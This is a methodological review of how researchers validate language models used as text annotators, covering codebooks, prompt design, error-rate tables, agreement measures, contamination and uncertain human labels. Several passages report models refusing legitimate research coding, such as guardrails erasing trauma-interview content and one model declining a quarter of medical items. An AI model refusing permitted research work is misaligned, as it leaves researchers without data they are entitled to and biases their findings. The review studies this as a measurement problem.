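# Validation standards for research that uses language models as annotators

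## Language models as coders: the terms and the procedure

Annotation, which social scientists also call coding, means assigning each item in a collection a category or score by a stated rule. It turns speeches, news stories or interview answers into data that a researcher can count. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether opposition to a city's congestion charge grew after the charge took effect might collect 50,000 social media posts from the months before and after, each of which needs a label, "opposes" or "does not oppose". For decades people supplied such labels. Since about 2023 researchers have increasingly used large language models, programs trained to continue text, which take the labelling rules and a post as input and return a label.

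Researchers use language models as coders mostly for scale. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that collections of news articles and party manifestos often exceed what people can annotate by hand. Researchers also want to save time and money. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine coding of interviews with 21 survivors of firearm violence. The human coders spent an average of 12 hours each, while the machine runs took 3.4 hours on average. Runs that processed whole interviews at once took about ten minutes but found fewer of the themes the human coders had found. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli's 2023 report that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers helped the practice spread, but standards lagged behind. In 2024, Törnberg called the field "something of an academic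 Wild West" in *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*. Using a model may save nothing on a small project, because writing and testing the instructions takes time that hand coding would not.

Researchers checked human coding long before they used language models as coders. Two or more people independently label the same items using the same rules, and the researcher computes how much they agree beyond what their label frequencies alone would produce. A common measure of this is Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Earlier automated methods, such as keyword dictionaries and classifiers trained on hand-labelled examples, had to match human labels, and researchers attributed any mismatch to the method. Most checks of language models follow the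 same pattern. The label that a model's label is checked against, usually a human one, is called the reference label.

### From codebook to finding

The work starts with a codebook, the written definitions and rules for labelling. For the congestion charge, the researcher has to decide whether a complaint about the enforcement cameras counts as opposition to the charge, and whether coders see a reply alone or with its thread. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, recommend giving each category a label, a one-sentence definition, clarifications of what falls inside and outside it, and examples of both. In a codebook they adapted for political violence in Pakistan, a riot cannot have a state force on either side, so students fighting police go under "violent political demonstration". Ordinary usage has no such restriction, so a model that follows it will mislabel those cases.

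Choosing the list of categories is a separate decision, and it matters particularly when the list includes a fallback such as "neutral" or "other". In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media, human annotators marked 46 posts as hateful, and the models on average put about 37 of them under a fallback label. Every post had a valid label, so a check for missing data would have found nothing.

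Next, the researcher puts the codebook into a prompt, the text given to the model, which usually consists of standing instructions followed by the one post to label. The researcher also picks the model and its version, decides whether to include worked examples or ask for reasoning first, and sets the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The configuration is the model version, prompt, settings and rule for reading the answer. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) suggests a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed for reproducibility, but warns that some variation can remain.

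Their running example, in which a model scores students' study goals from 0 to 2 for specificity, illustrates how much the prompt can matter. With a short prompt, the model's score was one point above the expert's in seven of ten conversations, and alpha was 0.222. In one of those cases, the model's stated reasoning described the goal as "specific, measurable, and actionable", although measurability and actionability are separate qualities that the score was meant to exclude. After several rounds of diagnosing problems and rewriting the prompt, alpha reached 0.894.

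The validation sample is the set of items that people code to check or correct the model's labels. If researchers revise a prompt until it matches a particular set of human labels, its agreement with those labels can overstate its accuracy on other items. Fang and colleagues therefore divide the human-coded items into three parts: 10–20% for drafting prompts, 40–60% for choosing among the finished candidates, and 20–30% for one final measurement. The study's error rate should come from this last part, because nobody used it for tuning.

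The model returns text, and a program has to turn that text into a label. Halterman and Keith took the first string in the output that matched a valid label. This worked well for the 12-category violence codebook. On a codebook for party manifestos with 142 categories, 45% of the 62 outputs they inspected broke the instructions, some with invented labels and some with more than one. (The model was Mistral-7B, which was small even then and has long since been surpassed.) One sentence in favour of education funding came back as "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)". A first-match rule records that as welfare, although the codebook expressly excludes education from that category. Many services now offer structured output, which restricts the answer to a fixed format such as a whole number from 0 to 2. This removes most of the parsing but can conceal a problem, since a model confined to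 "opposes" or "does not oppose" will return one of the two even for a post that never mentions the charge.

Current models still return no usable label for some items. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, 41 of 4,012 responses were blank, six of them from Claude Fable 5, and the human graders gave every blank a zero. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as wrong, so that abstaining on hard questions doesn't raise a model's score. This is reasonable for an exam but doesn't work for the 50,000 posts, where a missing label can't be recorded as "wrong". Recording a blank as "does not oppose" invents a label, and dropping the post changes which posts the study is about.

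*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes refusals, which are responses that the model's provider flags as declined, from malformed output, which is a completed answer that the program can't map to a label. The study measured how stable model verdicts are under rewording. It counted malformed output as disagreement, removed refusals from the calculation and reported the refusal rate separately. The separation mattered because one model declined a quarter of the items from a medical corpus, while another declined none when given identical prompts. Failure rates also vary between models in ordinary use. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that 9.7% of about 193,000 outputs went unlabelled because the models checking them failed, and that smaller models failed more often.

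The items lost this way are unlikely to be a random subset. In the interviews with firearm violence survivors, Zhu and colleagues found that the models' safety guardrails caused "substantial narrative erasure", removing the material the research was about. Among posts on a congestion charge, the abusive ones are the most likely to go missing, and those probably lean towards opposition. If 1,500 of the 50,000 posts have no label, the researcher can calculate the share opposed twice, first counting all of them as opposed and then none. The two results differ by three percentage points. That is more than a two-point rise, so a researcher who found such a rise would need to have the 1,500 posts read.

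The researcher then uses the labels in the downstream analysis, here a comparison of the share opposed before and after the charge began, or perhaps a regression of stance on date and district. The researcher either treats the labels as correct or accounts for their error rates in the estimate. Treating them as correct is easier, but it can bias the result even when accuracy looks high.

### Reading error rates from a two-by-two table

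Say two people independently code a random 500 of the posts and settle their disagreements by discussion. Their agreed labels serve as the reference. Setting them against the model's labels gives four counts, invented here for illustration:

| | Model: opposes | Model: does not oppose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference: opposes** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Reference: does not oppose** | 40 | 360 | 400 |
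| **Total** | 120 | 380 | 500 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of truly positive items that the labeller marks positive, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20 are misses. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that the labeller marks negative, here 360 of 400, or 90%. The other 40 are false positives. Precision is the share of items marked positive that are truly positive, here 80 of 120, or 67%.

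Accuracy, the share of all labels that match, is 88%, but a program that labeled every post "does not oppose" would score 80% while finding no opposition. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two coders and corrects for chance, is about 0.65 for the model in the table and zero for that program. All these figures also have sampling error. Recall, for example, is calculated from only 100 posts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 71% to 87%.

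The researcher wants the share of posts that oppose the charge, and the model's raw count gets it wrong. The true share in the sample is 20%, but the model marks 24%, which over the full collection would mean 12,000 opposing posts where there are about 10,000. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out the general case. The expected share marked positive is

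recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share),

which for the table is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24. The two kinds of error pull in opposite directions, so the size and even the sign of the bias depend on the true share. With these error rates the raw count is too high when fewer than a third of posts oppose the charge and too low when more than a third do. At exactly a third, the errors cancel.

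Precision is the riskiest of the rates to carry from one dataset to another, because it depends on how common the positive class is. If recall stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, but only 2% of posts oppose the charge, precision falls from 67% to 14%. In a sample with equal numbers of both classes, it would be 89%. Fang and colleagues recommend balancing the human-coded sample across categories. This is a sensible way to get enough positives to estimate recall, but precision in a balanced sample has to be reweighted to estimate precision in the full collection.

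### When the item is another model's answer

AI developers and outside testers often need to know how frequently a chatbot gives harmful answers, and they commonly use a second model to mark the answers. This second model is called a model grader, or a judge in many papers. The procedure is the same as the one above. In the safety benchmark *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the codebook is a written standard covering 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad financial advice. The items are a chatbot's replies to prompts designed to draw out dangerous content. A group of specialised models marks each reply as violating the standard or not, and people rate a small percentage of replies to check those marks. The downstream analysis is a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent.

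*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) checks its language-model grader much as a careful social scientist would. Six licensed clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between a chatbot and a user, who in some cases was at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and the grader received the same item text and instructions as they did. Alpha was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the grader and their consensus. As with posts, the coding rules affect the errors. The most severe behaviour present sets the rating on each of five dimensions of safety, so a single false alarm about a serious fault is enough to make the rating for that dimension wrong. If the model playing the user refused to continue the role-play, every dimension was rated "not relevant", which happened in one conversation.

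Refusals need more care in this setting because the word covers two events. When the grader refuses to mark a reply, the label is missing. When the chatbot under test refuses a dangerous request, the refusal is the behaviour being measured and needs validating like any other category. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two authors coded 100 query-response pairs and resolved their disagreements. The grader's decision on whether the chatbot had complied matched theirs in 95 cases (kappa = 0.857).

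The two-by-two table also applies when "positive" means "harmful". A miss is a harmful reply coded as safe. Harmful replies from a well-behaved chatbot are rare, so false positives can make up most of the replies counted as harmful. With the recall and specificity in the table, a chatbot that gives harmful replies 2% of the time would appear to do so 11% of the time.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluation and social science measurement have more in common than procedure. Harm, like ideology or democracy, is an abstract and contested concept that nobody can observe directly, so they propose that evaluators use the measurement theory that social scientists developed for such concepts.

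### Agreement, concept and finding

People who say they have "validated" a set of model labels may have answered any of three questions, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

The table shows whether the model agrees with human coders for one set of items and one configuration, but it cannot establish who is right when they differ. According to Nakamura and colleagues, a mismatch can mean that the model is wrong, that the human label is wrong, or that the text and the rule allow more than one defensible reading.

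Coders and a model can agree perfectly on a rule that measures the wrong thing, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels capture the concept. Halterman and Keith point to two well-known collections of protest data, one of which counts rallies in support of a person while the other excludes them. Labels faithful to the first would be poor data for a study that uses the second's definition. Wallach and colleagues give a case from AI evaluation, in which a researcher measures text that demeans social groups by counting certain linguistic patterns, and a colleague notices that the patterns leave out common slurs. More coders wouldn't have helped, because the gap was in the definition. Several kinds of evidence can address whether labels capture the concept, and *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), an audit of published papers, recorded which kinds each paper used.

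The model's errors can change a study's finding. Suppose opposition to the congestion charge truly rose from 20% to 30% of posts. With the error rates in the table, the model's count goes from 24% to 31%, which understates the rise but gets its direction right. Now suppose that opponents became sarcastic once the charge began, and recall on the later posts fell to 60%. The model's count goes from 24% to 25%, and the researcher reports that opinion barely moved. A validation sample that pooled the two periods would give a single recall figure between 60% and 80%, and would not show that recall had fallen.

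## How closely model labels agree with human coders

In the congestion-charge example, the model matched the coders' agreed label on 88% of posts, but kappa was only about 0.65. Studies that compare language models with human coders may report either percent agreement or kappa, and the same labels can look excellent or mediocre depending on which is reported.

### Percent agreement, kappa, alpha and F1

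Percent agreement is the share of items that two coders label identically. If one coder's labels serve as the reference, it equals accuracy.

Cohen's kappa corrects that share for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the human coders' share for each category times the model's share, summed over the categories. The human coders put 20% of the posts under "opposes" and the model put 24% there, so chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 0.656. Kappa is then (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656), or 0.65.

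Krippendorff's alpha pools all the coders' labels before calculating the agreement expected by chance. With two coders and a few hundred items, it is usually close to kappa. Researchers like it because it accepts any number of coders and tolerates missing labels. On an ordered scale, it can treat confusing 1 with 2 as a smaller error than confusing 1 with 5.

F1 leaves chance aside and combines precision and recall for one category:

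F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. True negatives don't appear in the formula, so a model can't raise its F1 by getting thousands of easy negatives right. When there are several categories, researchers often report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so a category with 20 items counts as much as one with 2,000.

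The measures diverge most when a category is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items are positive. A model that marks everything negative agrees with the reference 95% of the time. Chance agreement is also 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so kappa is zero. Another model finds 25 of the positives and wrongly marks 25 negatives as positive. It also makes 50 errors and agrees 95% of the time, but chance agreement is now 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is 0.045 / 0.095, or 0.47. The last row of the table shows the same number of errors in a collection where half the items are positive.

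| | Agreement | Kappa | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50 positives; model marks everything negative** | 95% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| **50 positives; model finds 25 and adds 25 false ones** | 95% | 0.47 | 50% | 0.50 |
| **500 positives; model misses 25 and adds 25 false ones** | 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.95 |

Real studies show the same gap. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about AI companions, a human rater and three language models agreed on about 87% of codes, but the kappas were only moderate. The study attributes this to one dominant category, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa. Reich, Thoms and Schrimpf (2025) also warn in *Introducing HALC* that small samples and skewed categories can distort reliability scores.

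Those grounds do not justify dismissing a low kappa. In the middle row of the table, the model misses half the positives, and a kappa of 0.47 is a fairer summary of that than 95% agreement. Kappa's imprecision is the more serious problem. If two coders each mark five of 100 texts as positive and agree on three of those, kappa is 0.58. If one coder changes a single label so that they share a fourth, kappa rises to 0.71. Nakamura and colleagues encountered this problem in their replications of political science studies, each with 100 texts. In four of the replications, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and the human coders agreed on more than 85% of texts while alpha stayed below 0.45. For a rare category, recall and precision, reported with their intervals, are more informative.

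### Crowd workers and experts as the comparison

The claim that language models code better than people took hold through comparisons with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave crowd workers and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, the same codebook they had written for their research assistants. They measured accuracy against the assistants' labels. The 6,183 tweets and news articles were mostly about content moderation, and the tasks ranged from judging relevance to choosing among 14 ways of framing a policy. On average, ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'.

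A model can be far more accurate than a weak baseline and still make many errors. When ChatGPT judged whether tweets were relevant, a task with only two possible answers, it was right for 83% of tweets by members of the US Congress but only 59% of a sample of content-moderation tweets from January 2023. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the calculation excluded every text on which the trained annotators disagreed.

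Gilardi and colleagues also reported that ChatGPT had higher "intercoder agreement" than the trained annotators: 97% at a low temperature and 91% at the default, against 79% for the annotators and 56% for the crowd workers. These figures aren't comparable, because the human ones measure agreement between two different people and ChatGPT's measure agreement between two runs of one model with identical settings. High agreement between runs doesn't show that the labels are correct, since a program that labelled every tweet "irrelevant" would agree with itself 100% of the time.

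Törnberg (2023), in *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, added experts to the comparison and used each senator's actual party as the true label, so the label didn't depend on human coders. GPT-4 classified 500 tweets, half from each party, that US senators had posted in the two months before the 2020 election as written by a Democrat or a Republican. It was more accurate than both political scientists who did the same task and than every individual crowd worker. It was also more accurate than the most common answer among ten workers per tweet, which was itself more accurate than the political scientists.

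Because the senators' parties are a matter of record, this is stronger evidence than agreement with human labels. But the two political scientists did not specialise in US politics, and the task differs from most coding because any clue that correlates with party helps. GPT-4 correctly labelled a Bible verse "Republican", explaining that Republicans more often invoke religion in public. A codebook for partisan rhetoric would probably exclude that verse. The crowd workers' performance also depended heavily on recruitment. In a trial without strict screening, their average accuracy was no better than chance. Törnberg then restricted the task to workers with a special qualification and added control questions.

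Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding* that models can also outperform experts on a harder task, locating policy positions in political texts.

The advantage over crowd workers has held up in newer tests. Nakamura and colleagues had 165 crowd workers code 20 texts from each of their replicated studies, half that the language models agreed on most and half that they agreed on least. They measured how well the workers and the models agreed with three PhD students, without assuming that the students were right. The crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did, on both easy and hard tasks. This is a good reason to prefer a capable model to untrained crowd workers, but whether it can replace trained coders is a separate question.

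### Test data the model may have seen

A high score also means less if the test data was in the model's training data. Language models are trained on large amounts of web text, which may include a public dataset's items and even its labels. This is called contamination, and it can make a model score higher on a well-known dataset than it would on a researcher's new one.

Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, argued that much of the early evidence had this weakness, and designed a test to avoid it. They took 27 coding tasks from 11 datasets used in recently published studies, choosing only data that was stored in password-protected archives or came directly from the original researchers. Experts had labelled 37% of the tasks, research assistants about 41% and crowd workers the rest. Pangakis and Wolken gave GPT-4 instructions based on each study's codebook, revised the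 instructions using 250 labelled texts, and scored GPT-4's labels on 1,000 others.

GPT-4's median accuracy across the 27 tasks was 0.85, and its median F1 was 0.71. On nine tasks either precision or recall fell below 0.5, so the model missed more than half the positives or produced more false positives than true ones. On three tasks both fell below 0.5. GPT-4 tended to mark too many items as positive, and its recall exceeded its precision on 20 tasks. For that reason Pangakis and Wolken suggest using the model as a first filter, with people reviewing everything it marks positive. They also trained smaller classifiers on the human labels, and these classifiers did better than GPT-4 when they had enough examples.

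Even on the same set of political speeches, F1 was 0.26 for one task and 0.81 for another. Contamination can't easily explain this gap, since the texts were the same, which suggests that the categories make a large difference. Pangakis and Wolken say they can't be certain why some tasks went badly, and their comparison doesn't separate the effect of private data from that of harder tasks.

Gilardi and colleagues checked for memorisation more directly, using tweets from January 2023 that were too recent for ChatGPT to have memorised. Its accuracy on relevance was 59% for these tweets, against 70% for similar tweets from 2020 and 2021. Memorisation would produce such a drop, but Gilardi and colleagues attributed it to the prompt because the errors centred on tweets about particular users' suspensions, which the prompt's instructions didn't illustrate. The result is compatible with either explanation.

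*Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs* (Lupo, Magnusson and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that models can code well without having seen the answers. It introduces new categories for how Swedish parliamentary documents describe fathers, such as "passive" or "active positive caring". GPT-4's training data may have included some of the documents, but nobody had published labels for them. Three trained political scientists coded 350 sentences, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

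That was an easy standard to meet, since the three political scientists' average F1 against each other was only 0.5 to 0.6. The prompt also included 15 worked examples whose labels all three had discussed and accepted, which probably moved the model's labels closer to their shared interpretation.

Researchers can also avoid contamination by testing models on newly written texts. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, whose first dataset consists of 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and coders sort them into sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions and statements about procedure. The ten best of 59 inexpensive models tested in September 2025 agreed with the reference labels on 97% to 99.8% of posts. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed on 80% of posts in the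 half of the dataset that has equal numbers in each category.

But the reference labels came from three models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Haman kept a post only if all three gave it the same label, and then checked the labels personally. The scores show that cheap models had caught up with the leading models of 2025 on clear cases. They don't measure agreement with a team of human coders, and they leave out the borderline posts, where such a team would spend most of its time.

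ContentBench is more useful for showing that models have trouble with sarcasm. Average recall across all 59 models was at least 93% for four of the categories but 52% for sarcastic criticism. One post used the words "deeply impressed" about a mindfulness trial that had raised scores by 0.8 points on a 100-point test. Only 11 models recognised the sarcasm, and the rest labelled the post sincere praise. The best models had mostly stopped making this mistake by late 2025, but Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, identified 4% of the most difficult sarcastic posts.

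### Recent models on explicit and interpretive categories

Content analysts call sarcasm a latent category because coders must infer it. A manifest category, such as the mention of a tax, is visible in the text. Reich and colleagues point out that people also code manifest categories more reliably than latent ones, so a model's score on a latent category means little without knowing how well people do on it.

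Nakamura and colleagues' replications compare how well models agree with human coders and how well the coders agree with each other, using models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Alpha among their three PhD students ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02, slightly worse than chance, for emotive rhetoric. For taxes it was 0.75. On the seven tasks where the students agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models' agreement with them was between 0.47 and 0.64. The exception was the small Mistral 7B. On the other seven tasks, the students averaged 0.28 and the same 12 models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

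The models matched these coders, but on half the tasks the coders barely agreed with each other. Few researchers would accept an alpha of 0.28 from a human team. Nakamura and colleagues gave the students no training or practice round for these tasks and had them work without discussing difficult cases, so that people and models would follow the same written instructions. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed better.

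How well a model compares with human coders can depend heavily on whether the humans' agreement is measured before or after their disagreements are resolved. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which coded how language models behave when a user pushes them, alpha among three human coders was 0.46 before anyone ruled on their disagreements and 0.79 afterwards. The second figure largely reflects the consistency of one person's rulings, as the paper acknowledges. Still, a model with an alpha of 0.5 would look as good as a person against the first figure and clearly worse against the second.

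The best recent comparison of models with experienced coders is *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026). Two people who had coded humanitarian interviews before read 150 invented refugee statements and chose the main unmet need in each from nine categories. They disagreed on 5.3% of the statements (alpha = 0.94), and a lead researcher settled those cases. In April 2026 the researchers ran 46 configurations of 20 models with the same codebook. Each configuration coded every statement seven times, and the researchers used its most frequent answer.

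Alpha between the model labels and the settled human labels ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large 3 to 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thirty-two of the 46 configurations reached 0.80, the level that Krippendorff's guidelines treat as reliable. A good model can come close to experienced coders when the codebook is clear and the choice is well defined. Agreement also depended on the setup. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.65 when it answered directly and 0.84 when it reasoned first.

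The better models' errors were often near misses. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the wrong main need in about 7% of its answers, but in most of these it picked another need that the speaker had presented as important. Models had more difficulty with less explicit needs. Marston and colleagues closely examined 14 models that had passed the 0.80 mark and found that 13 made disproportionately many errors on physical safety, compared with three on medical treatment. Six were weak at recognising discrimination. If a speaker described being turned away from a clinic because of their identity, these models tended to code a medical need, although the codebook expressly assigned such cases to discrimination. An agency that relied on those labels might send more medicine without addressing the discrimination that kept people from getting care.

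There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. KoboToolbox ran the study and, as the researchers disclose, offers AI-assisted coding on its own platform. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the statements from the researchers' outlines and was also one of the models tested. The researchers found no sign that this helped it, and it did not rank first. Real interviews are also likely to be messier than statements written by a model.

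Smaller models have done much less well on real political texts. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested six downloadable models, released between July 2024 and August 2025, in a compressed form that uses less memory. The models rated how far speakers in EU Council debates approved of a proposal, using a five-point scale. Human coders had reached an alpha of 0.82 on the part of this dataset that two people coded, while the models scored between 0.54 and 0.61. The models also sorted New Zealand parliamentary speeches into eight policy areas, and matched the trained human coder on only 41% to 51% of them.

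On a third task, judging whether a news excerpt described the US economy positively or negatively, all six models had an accuracy between 72% and 74%. Models this different rarely score so similarly by chance. The reference labels were averages of at least seven crowd workers' ratings, and those labels or the excerpts themselves may have limited the models' accuracy. Errors in human labels can lower a model's measured accuracy as well as raise it.

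McLaren and colleagues emphasise that no model was best on every task. Each of the four tasks had a different winner by macro-F1: Llama 3.1 for approval, Qwen 3 for sentences about the effects of climate change, DeepSeek R1 for economic news and GPT-OSS for policy areas. No model was best on every task under other measures either, but the winners changed, with accuracy giving a different winner on three of the four tasks. DeepSeek R1 had the highest accuracy and kappa of the six models on the climate sentences, but the lowest macro-F1.

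On the economic news task, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 both had an accuracy of about 73%, but Qwen 2.5's macro-F1 was 0.37 and Qwen 3's was 0.72. With only two categories and similar accuracy, that gap is very hard to explain unless the F1 calculation included extra categories. This would make sense if Qwen 2.5 occasionally returned something other than the two permitted answers. Standard software counts each different invalid answer as an extra category with an F1 of zero, and averaging two real categories at about 0.73 with two invalid ones at zero gives 0.37. If so, a handful of badly formatted replies halved the score, and anyone choosing a model by macro-F1 would have rejected Qwen 2.5 for a fault that a few lines of code could fix.

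Agreement is harder to measure when coders devise the categories themselves. Marston and colleagues cite a 2025 study of medical education transcripts in which GPT-4o applied a human-made codebook with 96% agreement and an average kappa of 0.71. When GPT-4 generated its own codes for the same project, 31% of its codes matched the human ones, 26% were reasonable alternatives, and 42% were not reasonable.

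*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of GPT-5. It used the adjusted Rand index, which measures how similarly two coders sort items into groups, whatever they call the groups, and corrects for chance. Agreement was 0.68 between human coders and 0.76 between GPT-5's runs. As with ChatGPT in 2023, the agreement between runs shows that the model is consistent, but not that a person would draw the same groups.

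Language is the least tested of these differences. Lupo and colleagues found that GPT-4 could match human coders on Swedish text, though in preliminary trials the models did better with English instructions than with Swedish ones. Swedish is also better represented online than most languages. Haman's review of earlier work cites poor results from off-the-shelf models on languages with little digital text, and the Bengali study *MultiSoc-4D* found that models put most hateful posts in a fallback category. ContentBench and the refugee statements are in English. A researcher with Bengali or Amharic posts can't assume that an alpha of 0.92 on English text will hold for those posts, and would need speakers of the language to code a sample.

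## When the human labels are themselves uncertain

Two people who code the same posts about a congestion charge will disagree on some of them, for different reasons. A tired coder marks "Scrap this charge now" as "does not oppose". The coders disagree about "Those cameras are a disgrace" because the codebook doesn't mention complaints about enforcement. "I suppose we'll all be walking, then" could be resentful or cheerful, so two careful coders who know the codebook well may read it differently.

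Carelessness is the easiest of these to deal with, because a correct label exists and another coder will probably find it. If three coders each mislabel 10% of posts and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority label is wrong on only 2.8%, so it makes a good reference label.

When the codebook is vague, a vote only shows which reading is more popular. The researcher has to decide whether camera complaints count, write the decision into the codebook and have people code the posts again. Nakamura and colleagues tried this on one of the political science tasks they replicated, about an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among their three coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders were the paper's authors and had already seen the texts, which may explain some of the rise. But the models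 had no memory of the first round, and several also reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

When competent coders disagree because the text itself is ambiguous, recoding won't produce a single correct label, and a majority vote hides the ambiguity. Nakamura and colleagues recommend marking such texts as ambiguous and, as with missing labels, calculating the result twice, once with all of them coded positive and once with all of them coded negative.

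The pattern of disagreement among coders can help explain why they disagreed, which an agreement score alone can't do. Careless mistakes should fall on texts more or less at random, while an ambiguous text should divide everyone. Nakamura and colleagues set aside one coder at a time and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. On the tasks where people agreed more, the models matched the coder they had set aside on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed and 66% when they split. The models also disagreed with one another more often on the texts that divided the coders. Two models picked at random gave different labels roughly 8% of the time when the coders were unanimous and 25% when they weren't.

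This makes carelessness unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. It doesn't prove that the disputed texts lack a correct label, because a difficult text can have one and still divide both people and models.

### When a mismatch is the model's error

When a model disagrees with human coders, we can conclude that the model is wrong only if every item has one correct label, the human label is that label, and the coders and the model worked from the same rules.

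Ambiguous posts have no single correct label, and human labels can be wrong even when a correct answer exists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) graded AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics by comparing their final answers with specialists' solutions. The evaluators first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems that it had solved. Consultation with the specialists revealed subtle errors in the original solutions, and after the specialists corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The evaluators also found that two prompts hadn't fully specified which conventions to use, a problem much like a vague codebook. The grading key now allows for the different conventions that the agents chose.

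Physicists can settle a disagreement between a human answer and a model's by redoing the calculation, but coders of political posts have no equally decisive check. Rechecking only the mismatches also introduces a bias, because it finds the human errors that counted against the model but misses those the model shares. Such shared errors are common when there are only two labels, though unlikely when the answer is a long number. A researcher who rechecks mismatches should also recheck some of the matches, ideally without knowing which label came from the model.

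Human coders and models may also apply different rules even when they use the same codebook, because coders who discuss hard cases often settle them in ways that nobody writes down.

### Error from the codebook, the coders, the prompt and the model

Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, divide labelling error into four sources: the codebook, the human reference labels, the prompt around the codebook, and the model. They tested SILICON, their procedure for reducing each in turn, on nine tasks from management research.

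On six tasks, GPT-4o's kappa with the human reference was 0.1 to 0.5 higher when the model used a codebook that research assistants had refined over several rounds of coding and discussion than when it used one written in a single attempt. This comparison favours the refined codebook by design because the reference labels came from people applying it, so it measures how much of the intended meaning the single-attempt version failed to convey. Moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt made no statistically detectable difference, and no model was best on all nine tasks.

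Cheng and colleagues compared two sources of human reference labels by having "experts" and "crowd workers" apply the same finished codebook to 200 to 300 documents per task. The experts agreed with one another more than the crowd workers did on all six tasks. For example, when coding the intent of customer-service messages, the experts had an average kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.23 for the crowd workers.

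The names "expert" and "crowd worker" are misleading. The experts were three undergraduates who had helped write the codebook, and the crowd workers were three other research assistants who had only received it. The gap between the two groups is therefore weak evidence about subject expertise or anonymous online workers. It probably reflects an understanding that the first three had developed in discussion and that the codebook didn't fully express. A model also has only the written codebook, and on message intent most models agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as models and crowd workers making the same mistakes. It could also mean that the codebook supports a reasonable reading that the experts had ruled out among themselves.

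Shared mistakes matter because they raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. For two categories, Cheng and colleagues' formula is

agreement = (1 − 2e) × T + e + J

where e is the human error rate, T is the model's true accuracy, and J is the extra agreement that arises when the model and the human choose the same label more often than their separate error rates would predict. The formula assumes that people are equally likely to err on either category, which is doubtful if, say, they often miss sarcastic opposition.

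Suppose the human labels are wrong on 5% of posts and the model is wrong on 2%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 93.2% of posts, and the human label is wrong in nearly three quarters of the disagreements. If the model instead makes all its errors on posts where the human labels are also wrong, agreement rises to 97%, although the model is no more accurate. A perfect model would agree with the human labels on only 95% of posts, so a researcher choosing by agreement would pick the less accurate model that repeats some of the human errors.

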